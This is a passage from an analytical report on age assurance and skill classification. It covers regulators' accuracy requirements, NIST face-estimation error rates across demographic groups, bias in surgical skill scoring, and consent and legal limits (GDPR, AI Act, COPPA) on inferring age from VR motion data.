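False admissions need a different process. Since children seldom complain about gaining access, a parent, another player or a moderator has to report the mistake. *AGs fight to keep kids safe* (2025) describes a draft New York rule that would have required operators to investigate such reports and to change a user's status to "minor" within ten business days of learning that the user was one, which could leave a child in adult spaces for two weeks. An operator could restrict the account as soon as someone reports it, but then players could silence an adult with a false report. For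 chat with strangers, a short restriction during the investigation probably does less harm than leaving a child in the chat.

### What regulators require

The European Commission's guidelines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, set out five criteria for age checks, which Lueks and colleagues summarise:

- **Accuracy:** how precisely the method places a user above or below an age limit, or within an age range.
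- **Reliability:** whether it works consistently in real conditions and uses trustworthy data.
- **Robustness:** how well it resists attempts to get around it, especially by minors.
- **Non-intrusiveness:** how far it interferes with rights such as privacy. If two methods are about equally effective, the platform must choose the less intrusive.
- **Non-discrimination:** whether it disadvantages or excludes particular groups.

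The criteria do not specify an error rate. Lueks and colleagues describe age checks under this law as recommended, and perhaps politically expected, but not an outright legal duty. Platforms do not have to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor.

The UK's Online Safety Act is stricter, requiring "highly effective" age assurance for some kinds of content, including pornography. Ofcom's criteria are technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* also says that providers using age estimation should apply a challenge age. Its *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* tells providers to consider alternatives when a method works well only for some users. The hand check is such a method, since at the middle threshold it refuses few people over 40 but more than 80% of those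 aged 18 to 24.

Ofcom decided against a numerical threshold, such as 99% accuracy, "at this stage", according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online*. Providers have not always followed Ofcom's qualitative rules. Five social media services in Ofcom's 2026 report used face estimation to control access to particular content, and four of them had no challenge age. Ofcom also has "serious doubts" about some age inference models, and wants services to replace or supplement these models unless the services have reliable evidence that they are highly effective.

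Australia requires social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep out under-16s, which describes what a company must do but sets no error rate. The British government presents its own test for age 16, "highly effective", as tougher, according to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban*. That phrase refers to the result, but it doesn't set an error rate either, so a company and a regulator can disagree about whether a gate meets either test.

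Biometric Update's *Highly effective age assurance poorly defined in Ofcom consult, says AVPA* reports an early proposal from the age-check providers' trade association that systems should keep out more than 95% of under-18s and more than 99% of under-16s. At its middle threshold, the hand check would meet the first target, keeping out about 97% of under-18s, but miss the second, keeping out about 98% of under-16s.

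New York's rules for the SAFE for Kids Act, which take effect on January 25, 2027, set a maximum false admission rate for each age group (Biometric Update, *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*). The last column below gives the size of the smallest test that could show with 95% confidence that a system meets each limit, if the system makes no mistakes in it.

| True age | Highest permitted false admission rate | Minors needed in a test with no mistakes |
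|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 8–13 | 1% | 299 |
| 14–15 | 2% | 149 |
| 16 | 8% | 36 |
| 17 | 15% | 19 |

The limits are loosest at the ages that are hardest to tell from 18, where a mistake also usually does less harm. The middle threshold of the hand check would probably fail, because it admits 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds. The strictest threshold made no mistakes, but the test included only 14 people of that age, too few to show that it meets the limits. Each method must pass a yearly test by an accredited outside body, according to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026).

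The published limits apply only to minors classed as adults. A gate that refused everyone would meet them all, so a low false admission rate does not by itself show that a gate works. Wrongly refusing adults matters less under the New York law than it would in a game. The law covers personalised social media feeds, and a user whom a platform cannot confirm as an adult can still use the service without such a feed. An adult wrongly shut out of a game's chat may have no comparable substitute. KGI (2025), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, asked New York to improve how its draft balanced accuracy with availability, because some methods have high error rates.

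Numerical limits let outsiders test a company's claim, and they stop each company from deciding privately how to weigh one kind of error against the other. However, the result depends on who is tested. A vendor that tests mostly 13-year-olds and pools the results will meet the limit for ages 14 and 15 more easily than one that tests each age separately. New York's separate limits reduce this problem, and a limit on false refusals among 18- to 24-year-olds would close the most obvious gap.

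### A novice admitted as an expert

The threshold rule also works for skill, with m as the cost of passing someone who is not ready and a as the cost of failing someone who is. In the lung-surgery study described earlier, Ghosh and colleagues set the pass mark where the novices' and experienced surgeons' curves cross. This is the best mark if both errors cost the same and the two groups are equally large. Neither is likely to be true when the decision is whether someone may operate on a patient.

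The earlier example had 100 people, most of them intermediates. If only the experienced surgeons should pass, raising the mark from 0.13 to 1.10 cuts wrong passes from about 39 to about eight but raises wrong failures from fewer than one to about four. The higher mark prevents roughly eight wrong passes for each additional wrong failure, so the original mark is better only if failing an experienced surgeon is more than about eight times as bad as passing an unready trainee. That might be true if a pass only opens a harder exercise, where an unready trainee wastes an hour, but it is very unlikely if a pass allows someone to operate unsupervised.

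A staged check also helps here. A surgeon who passes on the simulator can perform their first real operations under supervision, and the supervisor can step in if the score was wrong. A trainee who fails can ask a senior surgeon to assess a recording of the session, which requires no new personal data but takes the senior surgeon's time.

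## Who is misclassified more often?

A check with a low overall error rate can still make most of its mistakes on the same kinds of people. Errors caused by a person's build, face or way of moving also tend to recur, so someone who wrongly fails one check will probably fail the next.

### Three causes of unequal error

Software learns little about people who rarely appear in its training data. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* describes 11K Hands, a public collection of 11,076 hand photographs from 190 people, 96% of whom were in their twenties. A program that estimated everyone's age as 25 would be within five years for at least 96% of these people, but it would classify every child as an adult.

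Software also misclassifies some groups more often when it infers age from a trait that differs between groups. Suppose a virtual-reality game classes anyone under 160 centimetres tall as a child. If men average 177 centimetres and women 163, each with a standard deviation of 7, the rule misclassifies under 1% of men and about a third of women. Adding more women to the training data would not fix this, because many women are shorter than 160 centimetres, so the game would need a better signal. Inferring age from skin raises the same problem, because roughness and pigmentation appear on the hands of Caucasian and East Asian people at markedly different ages.

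Finally, the labels may be biased. A program inferred the age labels in HaGRIDv2, a larger collection with hand images of 7,303 people. If its estimates are three years too high for some group, a model trained on those labels will learn the same error. As with typed birthdays, testing on the same labels will not reveal it.

### Sex, region of birth and age in NIST's tests

The August 2025 edition of the NIST face evaluation breaks down results for 33 algorithms by sex and region of birth. For this comparison, Hanaoka and colleagues applied the Challenge 25 rule to photos from US immigration offices. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms wrongly passed a larger share of girls than of boys. Yoti's newest entry passed 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys. One of the three exceptions, from the company Daon, passed 6.7% of girls and 9.4% of boys.

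Those figures combine four ages, and 17-year-olds pass far more often than 14-year-olds, so a difference in the age mix could distort the comparison. The next table covers only 17-year-olds and shows the share that each algorithm judged to be 25 or older.

| Algorithm | Girls, West Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, West Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
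| Regula | 9% | 1.3% | 2% | 3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Innovatrics, second version | 22% | 1.4% | 2% | 6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Yoti, third version | 14% | 12% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Dermalog, second version | 14% | 29% | 31% | 5% | 5.4% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology, first version | 64% | 24% | 12% | 84% | 36% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology, second version | 9% | 26% | 14% | 10% | 37% | 6% |

Innovatrics' algorithm had its highest error rate for girls from West Africa, but Dermalog's passed about twice as many girls from East Asia and Eastern Europe as from West Africa. Neurotechnology cut its error for West African boys from 84% to 10% between versions but did not improve for East Asian boys. A game company therefore needs error rates for groups that match its own players, because neither an overall average nor another company's results will show which children its estimator misjudges.

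The groups of 17-year-olds range from 316 West African boys to 1,563 East Asian boys, so the larger gaps in the table are well beyond chance. The zeros are less certain than they look, because Hanaoka and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same photos, and resampling photos that produced no errors always gives zero errors. By the formula used earlier for the hand check, zero errors among 316 people is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9%.

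Hanaoka and colleagues expect the pattern of errors to vary by algorithm because each developer usually trains on its own images, and models are widely thought to do worse on groups that are scarce in the training data. NIST tests the algorithms without seeing how they work internally, so its results cannot confirm this explanation.

Region of birth is a rough stand-in for ethnicity. The six regions in NIST (2026) include no countries in the Americas, Western Europe or the Middle East, so the breakdown does not directly show how well the software works for Black or Hispanic teenagers born in the United States, who may make up a large share of an American game's players.

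A single fairness score can also mislead, because it doesn't show how high the error rates are. NIST uses the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between two groups' error rates divided by twice the average error rate, so 0 means every group has the same rate. An algorithm from Hangzhuo AIlu passed 34% to 68% of 17-year-old boys as 25 or older, depending on their region, while Regula's passed at most 3% from any region. Yet Regula's has the worse Gini coefficient, 0.66 compared with 0.15.

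Average error in years also differs between groups. Hanaoka (2025) reported in *FATE* that mean absolute error, averaged over ages 14 to 30, was lowest for Eastern European men (1.8 years) and highest for East African women (3.3 years). If errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, then at a cost ratio of 12 to 1 the buffer formula from the previous section gives about three years for the men and six for the women. A four-year buffer for everyone would therefore protect East African girls less than the operator intended.

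Newer algorithms have narrowed some of these gaps. In NIST's May 2026 update, Innovatrics brought its mean error for East African men and women below 3.5 years, and Cognitec reduced its error for East African women, according to Biometric Update. The publication also reported that in the February update, an algorithm from ROC was among the ten most accurate for every group except East Asians, for whom it ranked 12th and 13th.

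The group that is wrongly refused more often can differ from the group that is wrongly admitted more often. In the May results, the Onfido algorithm from Entrust wrongly refused 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men. An estimator that tends to judge female users older than male users of the same age will refuse more adult men than women and admit more underage girls than boys.

Young adults receive most of the false refusals under any buffer, even with perfect software. Challenge 25 sends everyone aged 18 to 24 to a further check by design. That is 7 of the 54 ages from 18 to 71, or 13% of adults if each age counts equally. Regula's algorithm refused 12.6% on this measure, so improving its accuracy could do little to reduce the total.

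Software misjudges some people's ages for reasons that demographic categories don't capture. NIST also tested its algorithms on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken almost daily since 2000. All six algorithms in the original test overestimated Kalina's age, typically by about five years, and the error often persisted across the whole period. Hanaoka and colleagues do not know why. Software that made the same error on a 17-year-old would estimate the teenager's age as about 22, whatever its average error for people of that sex and region.

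### What the skin-tone comparison can show

The hand-image study grouped participants by light, medium or dark skin tone. The best model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.926 for medium skin, 0.904 for dark and 0.881 for light. The researchers also compared the groups on a related measure that covers only strict thresholds and found no significant difference (p = 0.83 for every pair). They conclude that the method is robust to skin tone.

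That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The test group had 66 people, and about 24% of all participants had light skin, so it probably included about 16 light-skinned people, perhaps seven of them minors. An AUC from so few people can easily be wrong by 0.15 in either direction, more than three times the largest gap between the groups. The significance test compared five trained versions of the model, apparently on the same test group, so it does not account for how much the result might change with different people.

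The skin-tone labels are also approximate. The researchers measured colour from one photograph of each person, under uncontrolled lighting and without a reference card. If this put some people in the wrong group, a real difference between the groups would look smaller. The study does not compare error rates by sex.

### Biased scores for surgeons

Software that rates surgeons can be biased too. In *Human Visual Explanations Mitigate Bias in AI-Based Assessment of Surgeon Skills*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) tested a system that judges skill from videos of robotic operations at three hospitals in the United States and Europe. They found that the system rated good work as poor, and poor work as good, at different rates for different groups of surgeons.

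The researchers then trained the system to identify the parts of each video that human experts had marked as explaining their rating, as well as to give a score. This reduced both kinds of bias and made the ratings more accurate across the hospitals, while the other corrections they tried worked inconsistently. They found similar results for medical students. The training may have helped because it made the system rely more on the surgeon's technique and less on incidental features of the video.

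This correction assumes that the experts' ratings are fair. Suppose two groups of trainees are equally skilled, but supervisors rate one group 0.3 standard deviations too low. If the pass mark were the other group's average rating, 50% of that group would pass but only 38% of the underrated group. A classifier that reproduced the supervisors' ratings perfectly would have a measured accuracy of 100% and the same 12-point gap in pass rates.

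Researchers do not seem to have run a comparable test on simulator classifiers such as the Virtual Operative Assistant. That study had 50 participants, and the classifier made four errors, so breaking the errors down by sex or ethnicity would show very little.

### Disability, body size, handedness and inexperience

For most of these groups, no error rate seems to be public, and some studies excluded the people concerned. The hand-image study turned away anyone with epilepsy, motion sickness or a condition affecting hand mobility, so its results cannot show how the software would classify someone with arthritis or a hand that does not open fully. These people might also struggle to hold a hand in the position the camera needs.

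Software that infers age from body measurements is particularly at risk of misclassifying short adults and wheelchair users. A seated adult's headset is about 1.2 metres above the floor, close to the eye level of a standing eight- or nine-year-old. Arm span would still suggest an adult, but a model trained only on standing players might give more weight to height. An adult with dwarfism may have both the height and the arm span of a child, so the software could classify them as a child in every session.

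Glasses are one of the few features of this kind that researchers have measured. Four of the six algorithms in NIST's original test made larger errors when people wore glasses. The breakdown by sex and region used immigration-office photos of people without their glasses, so it may understate the errors for users who wear them.

A classifier that treats each hand differently could misclassify left-handed surgeons. The simpler model in the Kobe study of robotic surgery uses the variation in the right hand's speed and the number of peaks in the left hand's speed. If a left-handed surgeon swaps the hands' roles, both measures describe the wrong hand. Developers could avoid this by recording which hand is dominant. The hand-image check is less likely to have this problem, because its researchers photographed both hands and randomly mirrored the images in training.

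Neurodivergent users, such as autistic people and people with ADHD, may play, write or move differently from others of their age. An account-based model may underestimate the age of an adult who spends hours in a game popular with children. Neither Roblox nor Discord appears to publish error rates for neurodivergent users, and a company would need volunteers to disclose a diagnosis to calculate them.

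Older people should have little trouble with a hand-based gate at 18, since nobody over 50 was refused at the recommended threshold in the study. Estimates based on movement are less certain, because slow reaching can come from age, an impairment or using the controllers for the first time, and the Beat Saber study included neither children nor complete beginners. A service could reduce errors about newcomers by ignoring their first few sessions, but it would then have no estimate for them during that time.

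Measuring these errors would require recruiting people from the groups concerned. To show with 95% confidence that a gate refuses fewer than 5% of adult wheelchair users, a study would have to test at least 59 of them and record no refusals. A general sample of 436 people would probably include only a few wheelchair users.

### Equal accuracy, unequal refusals

One age threshold can treat two groups very differently even when overall accuracy is the same for both. Suppose each group has 500 users aged 16 and 500 aged 20, and the system admits anyone whose estimated age is at least 18. For people of the same age, the estimates have a standard deviation of two years. They are a year too high on average in one group and a year too low in the other.

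| Group | 16-year-olds admitted | 20-year-olds refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a year too old | 154 (31%) | 33 (7%) | 81% |
| Judged a year too young | 33 (7%) | 154 (31%) | 81% |

The mean absolute error is also the same for both groups. A company that published only these two figures would appear to treat the groups equally, although adults in one group are more than four times as likely to be refused as adults in the other, whose children are more than four times as likely to get in.

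Raising the threshold to 19 for everyone would cut false admissions in the group judged too old from 31% to 16%, but it would refuse half of the adults in the other group. Thresholds of 19 for the first group and 17 for the second would bring both error rates to 16% in both groups, but the operator would have to know which group each user belongs to. If the groups differ by ethnicity, that means collecting or guessing sensitive information and openly applying a different rule to each ethnic group. Correcting the estimator is better because the operator does not have to sort users by group before admitting them.

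### When the people refused cannot appeal

Adults who are wrongly refused can usually get in by showing a document, but not everyone has one. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of US adults and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds have no driving licence or similar photo ID, and that people on lower incomes are more likely to lack one. Homeless people, migrants and international visitors are also less likely to have the documents a service expects. An EU citizen living in another member state may lack the right national ID.

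Young adults are therefore more likely both to be wrongly refused and to lack a document that would correct the mistake. At the hand check's recommended threshold, the gate refused 86% of the images of 18- and 19-year-olds, though those images came from only four people. If 30% of people that age had no suitable document, about 26% would be refused and unable to correct the mistake. Among people in their forties, the gate refused 7%, and if 11% of them lacked a document, fewer than 1% would be refused and unable to correct it.

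The same can happen between groups of the same age. Suppose each group in the last example has 1,000 adults aged 20, and that 5% of the group judged too old and 20% of the group judged too young have no document.

| | Judged a year too old | Judged a year too young |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the estimator | 67 | 309 |
| Still shut out after a document check | 3 | 62 |

The second group is refused almost five times as often, but permanently shut out about 18 times as often. An audit that measured only the estimator's error rate would miss most of this gap. A service could narrow it by accepting other evidence, such as a credit card or a human review, but Lueks and colleagues warn that fallbacks can create tiers, where some users get in with little loss of privacy, others have to give up much more privacy, and some might never get in.

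### Identity checks exclude people too

Defenders of age estimation can fairly reply that a document check for everyone would be worse. In the example, it would shut out 50 adults in the first group and 200 in the second, compared with 3 and 62 when estimation comes first. Estimation widens the ratio between the groups but shuts out fewer adults in both, so an operator who looked only at the ratio would choose the method that excludes more people.

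But the estimator in this example also admits 31% of the 16-year-olds in one group, so the comparison with documents is not a fair one. To cut that to 1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 21.7. The estimator would then refuse so many 20-year-olds that about 31 in the first group and 180 in the second would still be shut out after the document check. Most of the advantage over documents disappears for people this close to the age limit, but it remains for 40-year-olds, nearly all of whom would pass without showing a document.

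A fair comparison between methods therefore needs several things:

- The same users, including people without documents, without a suitable camera and with disabilities.
- Similar rates of false admission, reported separately for each group of children.
- The whole process, including fallbacks, appeals and people who give up partway.
- The number of adults finally excluded in each group, as well as the ratio between groups.
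- The personal data that each route requires.

The evidence for such a comparison is uneven. In the 85 publications that Ma and colleagues reviewed, concerns about accuracy, error and fairness tended to appear together with algorithmic age estimation. Researchers have paid less attention to how often document checks fail and for whom. People who have a document can still fail a check, for example because the scanner does not recognise a foreign passport or their phone lacks the hardware to read it. Older people and others who find technology difficult may also abandon a check they could in principle pass, and a service that counts only completed checks will leave them out of its error rate.

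## Can people consent to being classified in the background?

Software may infer a user's age or skill from play or movement without the user ever finding out, whereas someone who holds a passport up to a camera knows that a check is happening. This makes valid consent hard to obtain, because the person must know what they are agreeing to, be free to refuse, be capable of deciding, and agree to a specific purpose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a clear act of agreement, so continuing to play does not count as consent.

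Background classification usually fails at least one of these conditions, and with children it can fail all of them. Such classification can still be lawful, because data protection law allows grounds other than consent. But the service then has to justify the classification itself rather than rely on a box the user once ticked.

### What players do not know about their movements

Most people would probably guess that a headset records where their hands are, but far fewer would guess that the recording can identify them. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion*, tested this on 55,541 players of Beat Saber. They trained software on five minutes of movement per player, then had it pick each player out of the whole pool using recordings from other sessions. It was right 94.33% of the time with 100 seconds of movement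 and 73.20% of the time with 10 seconds. A random guess would be right about once in 55,000 tries.

The software could recognise only players whose earlier recordings it had, and it knew where the blocks were in the game. It therefore could not identify a stranger, but it could link a new, anonymous account to an old one. In the study of age described earlier, software using the same kind of recordings placed only 78% of players in the right one of two age groups. A company that collects motion data to estimate age can therefore do so only roughly, but it can recognise returning players very well.

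By the usual standards, the players had agreed to share their recordings. They chose to install the extension that uploads them, and its privacy policy covers data analysis. But a recording uploaded to prove a high score can be used for more than the player had in mind. The extension dates from May 2022, and the largest earlier study had identified people among only 511 users, so nobody could have told the first players that software would identify them among more than 50,000 players.

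Players may also overestimate how well an avatar hides them. As Ibragimov and colleagues point out, someone who changes their avatar and username still moves the same way. Another player can record the avatar on screen and reconstruct the movements from the video.

Privacy notices often do not fill these gaps. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Store Privacy Measurement of Virtual Reality App Ecosystem*, examined 6,565 apps from five app stores. Developers had not declared their use of sensitive data for a third of the apps, and 21.5% of the apps had no valid privacy policy. In the two stores where the researchers could also analyse the code of free apps, almost a fifth of apps collected sensitive data, such as eye or hand movements, without correctly declaring it.

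A useful notice could be short: "We use your movements to estimate whether you are an adult. The same data can identify you." It should also state how likely the estimate is to be wrong, which few operators publish. A more detailed notice shows children which signals to fake. This risk is small for signals a child cannot easily change, such as account age, and larger for signals such as time of play.

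### When refusing costs access

Under the GDPR, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse without being worse off. Regulators and courts must also consider whether a company makes a service conditional on data the service does not need. A headset has to track movement to draw the scene, but it can do this without estimating age. A player who accepts the tracking has therefore not freely consented to the age estimate.

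Refusing can be impossible in practice. A user can decline to take a selfie, but nobody can play in a headset without making movements that a system could analyse. Someone who does not want a service to analyse their account history may have to close the account and lose touch with friends. When a service offers a choice, users who refuse usually get restricted settings, as Discord users do when their age is unconfirmed.

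Refusal can also look suspicious. If children have the strongest reason to avoid an age check, an operator will be tempted to treat everyone who avoids one as a child. Adults who refuse for privacy reasons then get the same restrictions. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that many people who depend on anonymity, such as abuse survivors, political dissidents and young LGBTQ+ people, will stop taking part if they have to submit a face scan or identity document. Background inference spares them the upload, but anyone who fears being traced may dislike the profiling just as much.

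People are under more pressure to consent when the organisation asking also gives out marks or jobs. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined a municipality whose secondary school had used face recognition to register the attendance of 22 pupils. Their guardians had consented, but the authority found the consent invalid because pupils depend on the school. The same reasoning would apply to software that infers a pupil's age or confusion from movement.

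Surgical trainees are in a similar position. Residents expect supervisors to assess their operations without asking for consent. But a simulator records far more than an assessor's notes contain, and a hospital could later use the recordings in hiring. A trainee who may have to ask the same hospital for a job can hardly refuse. The hospital could offer assessment by a senior surgeon instead, but trainees would have to be able to choose it without penalty.

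### When consent depends on the child's age

In the EU, a child can consent to an online service's use of their data from an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. Below that age, a parent must consent. A service that relies on consent to estimate age runs into a circle:

1. It needs permission to process data about the user's age.
2. If the user is too young to consent, the permission must come from a parent.
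3. To know whether the user is too young, the service needs to know their age.
4. To find out their age, it has to process the data for which it needs permission.

Lueks and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle that the law has not yet solved. Estimating a user's age does not break the circle, because the service must process the data first. Relying on estimates would also let some children consent for themselves too early. Under the assumptions used earlier for Roblox's face check, software would classify about 13% of children who have just turned 11 as 13 or older, and the service would wrongly accept their consent.

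Services have several ways around the circle, each with a cost:

- **Ask for a birthday.** This collects little data, but many children will type a false one.
- **Treat everyone as a child until shown otherwise.** Under the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, a service likely to attract children must either do this or have a reliable way of telling children from adults. Nobody needs to be profiled, but adults have to prove their age to get the full service.
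- **Ask someone who already knows.** A parent may have set the child's age on the device, or an app store may hold it. This works only if the parent entered the right age.
- **Rely on a legal ground other than consent.** This breaks the circle in law, but the child and the parent lose their say.

A parent's consent also protects some children better than others. Parents can judge what suits their own child, but Lueks and colleagues note that some will not engage. They also warn that relying on parental consent can harm young people seeking support without their parents' knowledge, such as some LGBTQ+ teenagers. For a 15-year-old, it would be fairer to ask both the parent and the teenager.

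### From one purpose to several

Consent to one use of data does not cover every other use. Motion data makes this hard to enforce, because developers can infer many different traits from the same recording. Ibragimov and colleagues explain that researchers can often keep the same data and learning method and change only the labels. A program that learned to recognise individuals from labelled recordings can learn to infer gender instead once someone replaces the names with genders. A developer with suitable labels could use the same method to infer age, health or stress.

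Services can also reuse data collected for other purposes to check age. Roblox, as described earlier, retrains a profile from its game recommendation software to predict age. Users who accepted recommendations have not agreed to an age check. This reuse may still be easier to defend than collecting new data, because Roblox already holds the profile. It is worse for a service to record eye movements to protect children and later use them to find out which advertisements hold attention, because the safety purpose has then served as a pretext.

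Motion data can also be reused to link a person's accounts. Ibragimov and colleagues give the example of an attacker who learns the password to one account, uses movement to find the same person's other accounts, and tries the password there. A player who agreed to share motion data in one game would hardly expect it to endanger an account in another.

For consent to be specific, a service would need to name each use and let people refuse one without refusing the others. That is realistic for two or three uses, but much less so when developers can think of new ones years after the recording.

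### What surveys show

People support age checks in general much more than they support watching users to guess their age. The largest relevant survey is the Australian Social Research Centre's *Age Assurance Consumer Research* (2024), which questioned 3,140 adults for the government. It asked which types of data they would be comfortable sharing to check their age online:

| Method | Adults comfortable |
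|---|---|
| Identity card showing age | 67% |
| Digital code that confirms age | 50% |
| Face scan or voice recognition | 38% |
| Phone or computer settings | 27% |
| Technology that tracks online activity to guess age | 16% |
| Credit card | 16% |
| Letting some people see bank details | 8% |

Trust in the company matters as well as the method. About 41% of adults were very willing to give personal information to a government identity system for an age check, while 7% were very willing to give it to the websites, apps and games they use. More than half were not willing to give it to those services at all.

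The wording of a question can change the result. In the online discussions that accompanied the survey, participants tended to be more comfortable with facial estimation or "consenting to AI estimation" than with handing over identity documents, the reverse of the survey's order. The word "consenting" suggests a choice, whereas "tracks your online activity" suggests being watched. Some of the gap may also arise because such discussions are small and their participants self-selected.

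There is less evidence about teenagers. In the survey, about 64% of the 367 respondents aged 13 to 17 were okay with showing their age by answering questions such as their name and date of birth, 48% by showing identification and 41% by using their face. They were not asked about tracking. Lueks and colleagues report that both adults and teenagers in this research rated activity profiling lowest, but the original findings are less clear. In the discussions, participants as a whole were usually least comfortable with profiling, while young people were often least comfortable with biometric methods such as face scans.

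Later surveys do not fill the gap. In Ipsos' *Online Safety Act* (2025), 69% of British respondents supported age checks on platforms that may host harmful content, ranging from 61% of those under 35 to 76% of those aged 55 to 75. Yet Lueks and colleagues cite a 2025 Ipsos finding that only 37% would show proof of age to use social media. Ipsos' *Britons back Online Safety Act’s age checks* calls this combination of support and scepticism a paradox. Support and scepticism are easier to reconcile if people support checks that they expect to affect others.

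In a survey by the online safety organisation Internet Matters, 85% of children and 80% of parents were comfortable with children having to verify their age when signing up to a platform. Biometric Update's *UK consultation shows overwhelming support for social media age limits* (2026) reports that 89% of parents and carers who answered a government consultation wanted a legal minimum age for social media. People who answer consultations tend to hold strong views, so that figure cannot be generalised to all parents. Neither result concerns classification from play or movement.

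Lueks and colleagues also warn that what people report in surveys may differ from what they do. Many Roblox users completed an age check, but they needed it to chat, so their compliance does not show that they were comfortable. Surveys can help decide what a service should be allowed to do, but they cannot replace the consent of the person classified, since the 16% who accept tracking cannot consent for the other 84%.

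### What European law accepts

Article 6 of the GDPR allows organisations to process personal data without consent on grounds that include a contract, a legal obligation, a public task and the organisation's "legitimate interests". A game company that classifies users without asking would most likely rely on legitimate interests. It must then show that the classification is necessary and that users' rights, especially children's, do not outweigh its interest. Users also have a right to object.

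The children's age limits described above come from Article 8 and apply only when the company relies on consent. A company that relies on legitimate interests avoids the circularity but must pass that balancing test. European data protection authorities expect age checks to be proportionate to the risk, so demanding an identity document for every low-risk service would usually be excessive.

Article 9 gives stronger protection to biometric data, but only when an organisation processes it to identify someone uniquely. Motion data that could identify one player among 55,000 probably falls outside this protection if software uses it only to estimate age. If a company used the same data to check whether the account holder was still wearing the headset, Article 9 would apply, and the company would normally need explicit consent. Article 9 also covers health data, so it could apply if software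 infers a tremor or an impairment from unusual movement.

Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such a decision is allowed, the person usually has the right to human review and to contest it. Choosing a background colour clearly has no such effect, while barring a trainee from a course probably does. Losing chat in a game is harder to judge, but it may well be significant for a teenager whose friends all meet there.

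A company cannot avoid Article 22 simply by buying its estimates from a vendor. In the 2023 SCHUFA case on credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. An age estimate that determines whether a user can chat resembles a credit score in this respect.

Article 28(3) of the Digital Services Act says that platforms need not process extra data to find out who is a minor, so a platform that starts recording eye movements to estimate age can hardly argue that the Act forced it to. The article does not forbid such processing, but the European Commission's guidelines allow only the age-related data that is strictly necessary for the purpose. German law adds that services must allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where this is feasible and reasonable, which may conflict with age checks that require an account.

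The EU's AI Act deals with classification more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned software that uses biometric data to sort people by traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The ban does not list age, but the Act treats systems that infer sensitive or protected characteristics from biometric data as high-risk, and EU equality law protects age. Estimating age from a face, a hand or movement may therefore count as high-risk, while inferring it from how old an account is would not involve biometric data.

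Software that steers a student's learning, or decides which level of education a student can reach, is also high-risk under the Act. This probably covers a virtual lesson that becomes easier when software infers a younger age, and a simulator that decides whether a surgical trainee can move on. Developers of such systems must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. The Act as passed starts these duties in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

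Since February 2025, the Act has also banned inferring emotions from biometric data in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, and consent does not lift the ban. It is unclear whether the ban covers confusion, which the headset study by Wen and Miller tried to detect from head and hand movement. The Act's preamble lists emotions such as anger, surprise and satisfaction, and excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, but does not mention confusion. A school would be unwise to assume that a system for detecting it is allowed. The ban also applies to teaching hospitals, which are both workplaces and places of education.

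### What US law requires

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The main federal rule for children, which implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), requires a service to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed to children, and to others once they actually know that a user is under 13. A confident inference that a user is under 13 may count as actual knowledge, which gives companies a reason to avoid inferring age.

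The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, amended the rule in 2025. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The new definition of personal information includes biometric identifiers that "can be used" to recognise someone, such as gait patterns. Because the definition depends on what the data can be used for, headset movement may well qualify even if a company uses it only to estimate age.

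The FTC also considered covering all data derived from a child's voice, gait or face, but decided against it. It excluded data inferred from sources other than the child, but not an age inferred from the child's own play. Operators may use device identifiers without parental consent to run a service, but not to "amass a profile on a specific individual". Inferring a child's age from months of activity comes close to amassing such a profile.

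During the revision, one industry commenter asked for an exception for photographs used to estimate age. The FTC had not proposed one and did not add it. Ten months after publishing the rule, it changed course in practice. In a policy statement of February 25, 2026, the FTC promised not to enforce the parental consent requirement against operators that collect data solely to determine age, if they meet six conditions:

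- They use the data for nothing else.
- They delete it promptly once they have determined the age.
- They share it only with companies that can keep it secure.
- They give parents and children clear notice.
- They protect it with reasonable security.
- They take reasonable steps to check that the method is likely to be accurate.

This solves the circular problem of age and consent for a selfie check, which has one purpose and whose data can be deleted afterwards. The single-purpose condition is hard to meet for background inference, because a headset also uses the motion data to run the game and a platform also keeps play history for recommendations.

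The statement is also weaker than a change in the law. It creates no rights, and the FTC can still act in individual cases, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting Age-Verification Technology* (2026). It does not cover services aimed mainly at children under 13, which must still treat every user as a child. It lasts until the FTC amends the rule or withdraws the statement.

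The rule still does not define when a school may authorise data collection in place of parents. The FTC proposed adding this, but left it out to avoid a conflict with planned changes to the law on education records. It continues to apply its older guidance.

Illinois's biometric law requires companies to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's hand or face geometry, among other identifiers, and individuals can sue. An employer can make the release a condition of the job, so a hospital could lawfully require consent that the GDPR would probably reject as not freely given. Texas also requires notice and consent, but only the state can sue. Washington's health privacy law covers gait patterns that contain identifying information.

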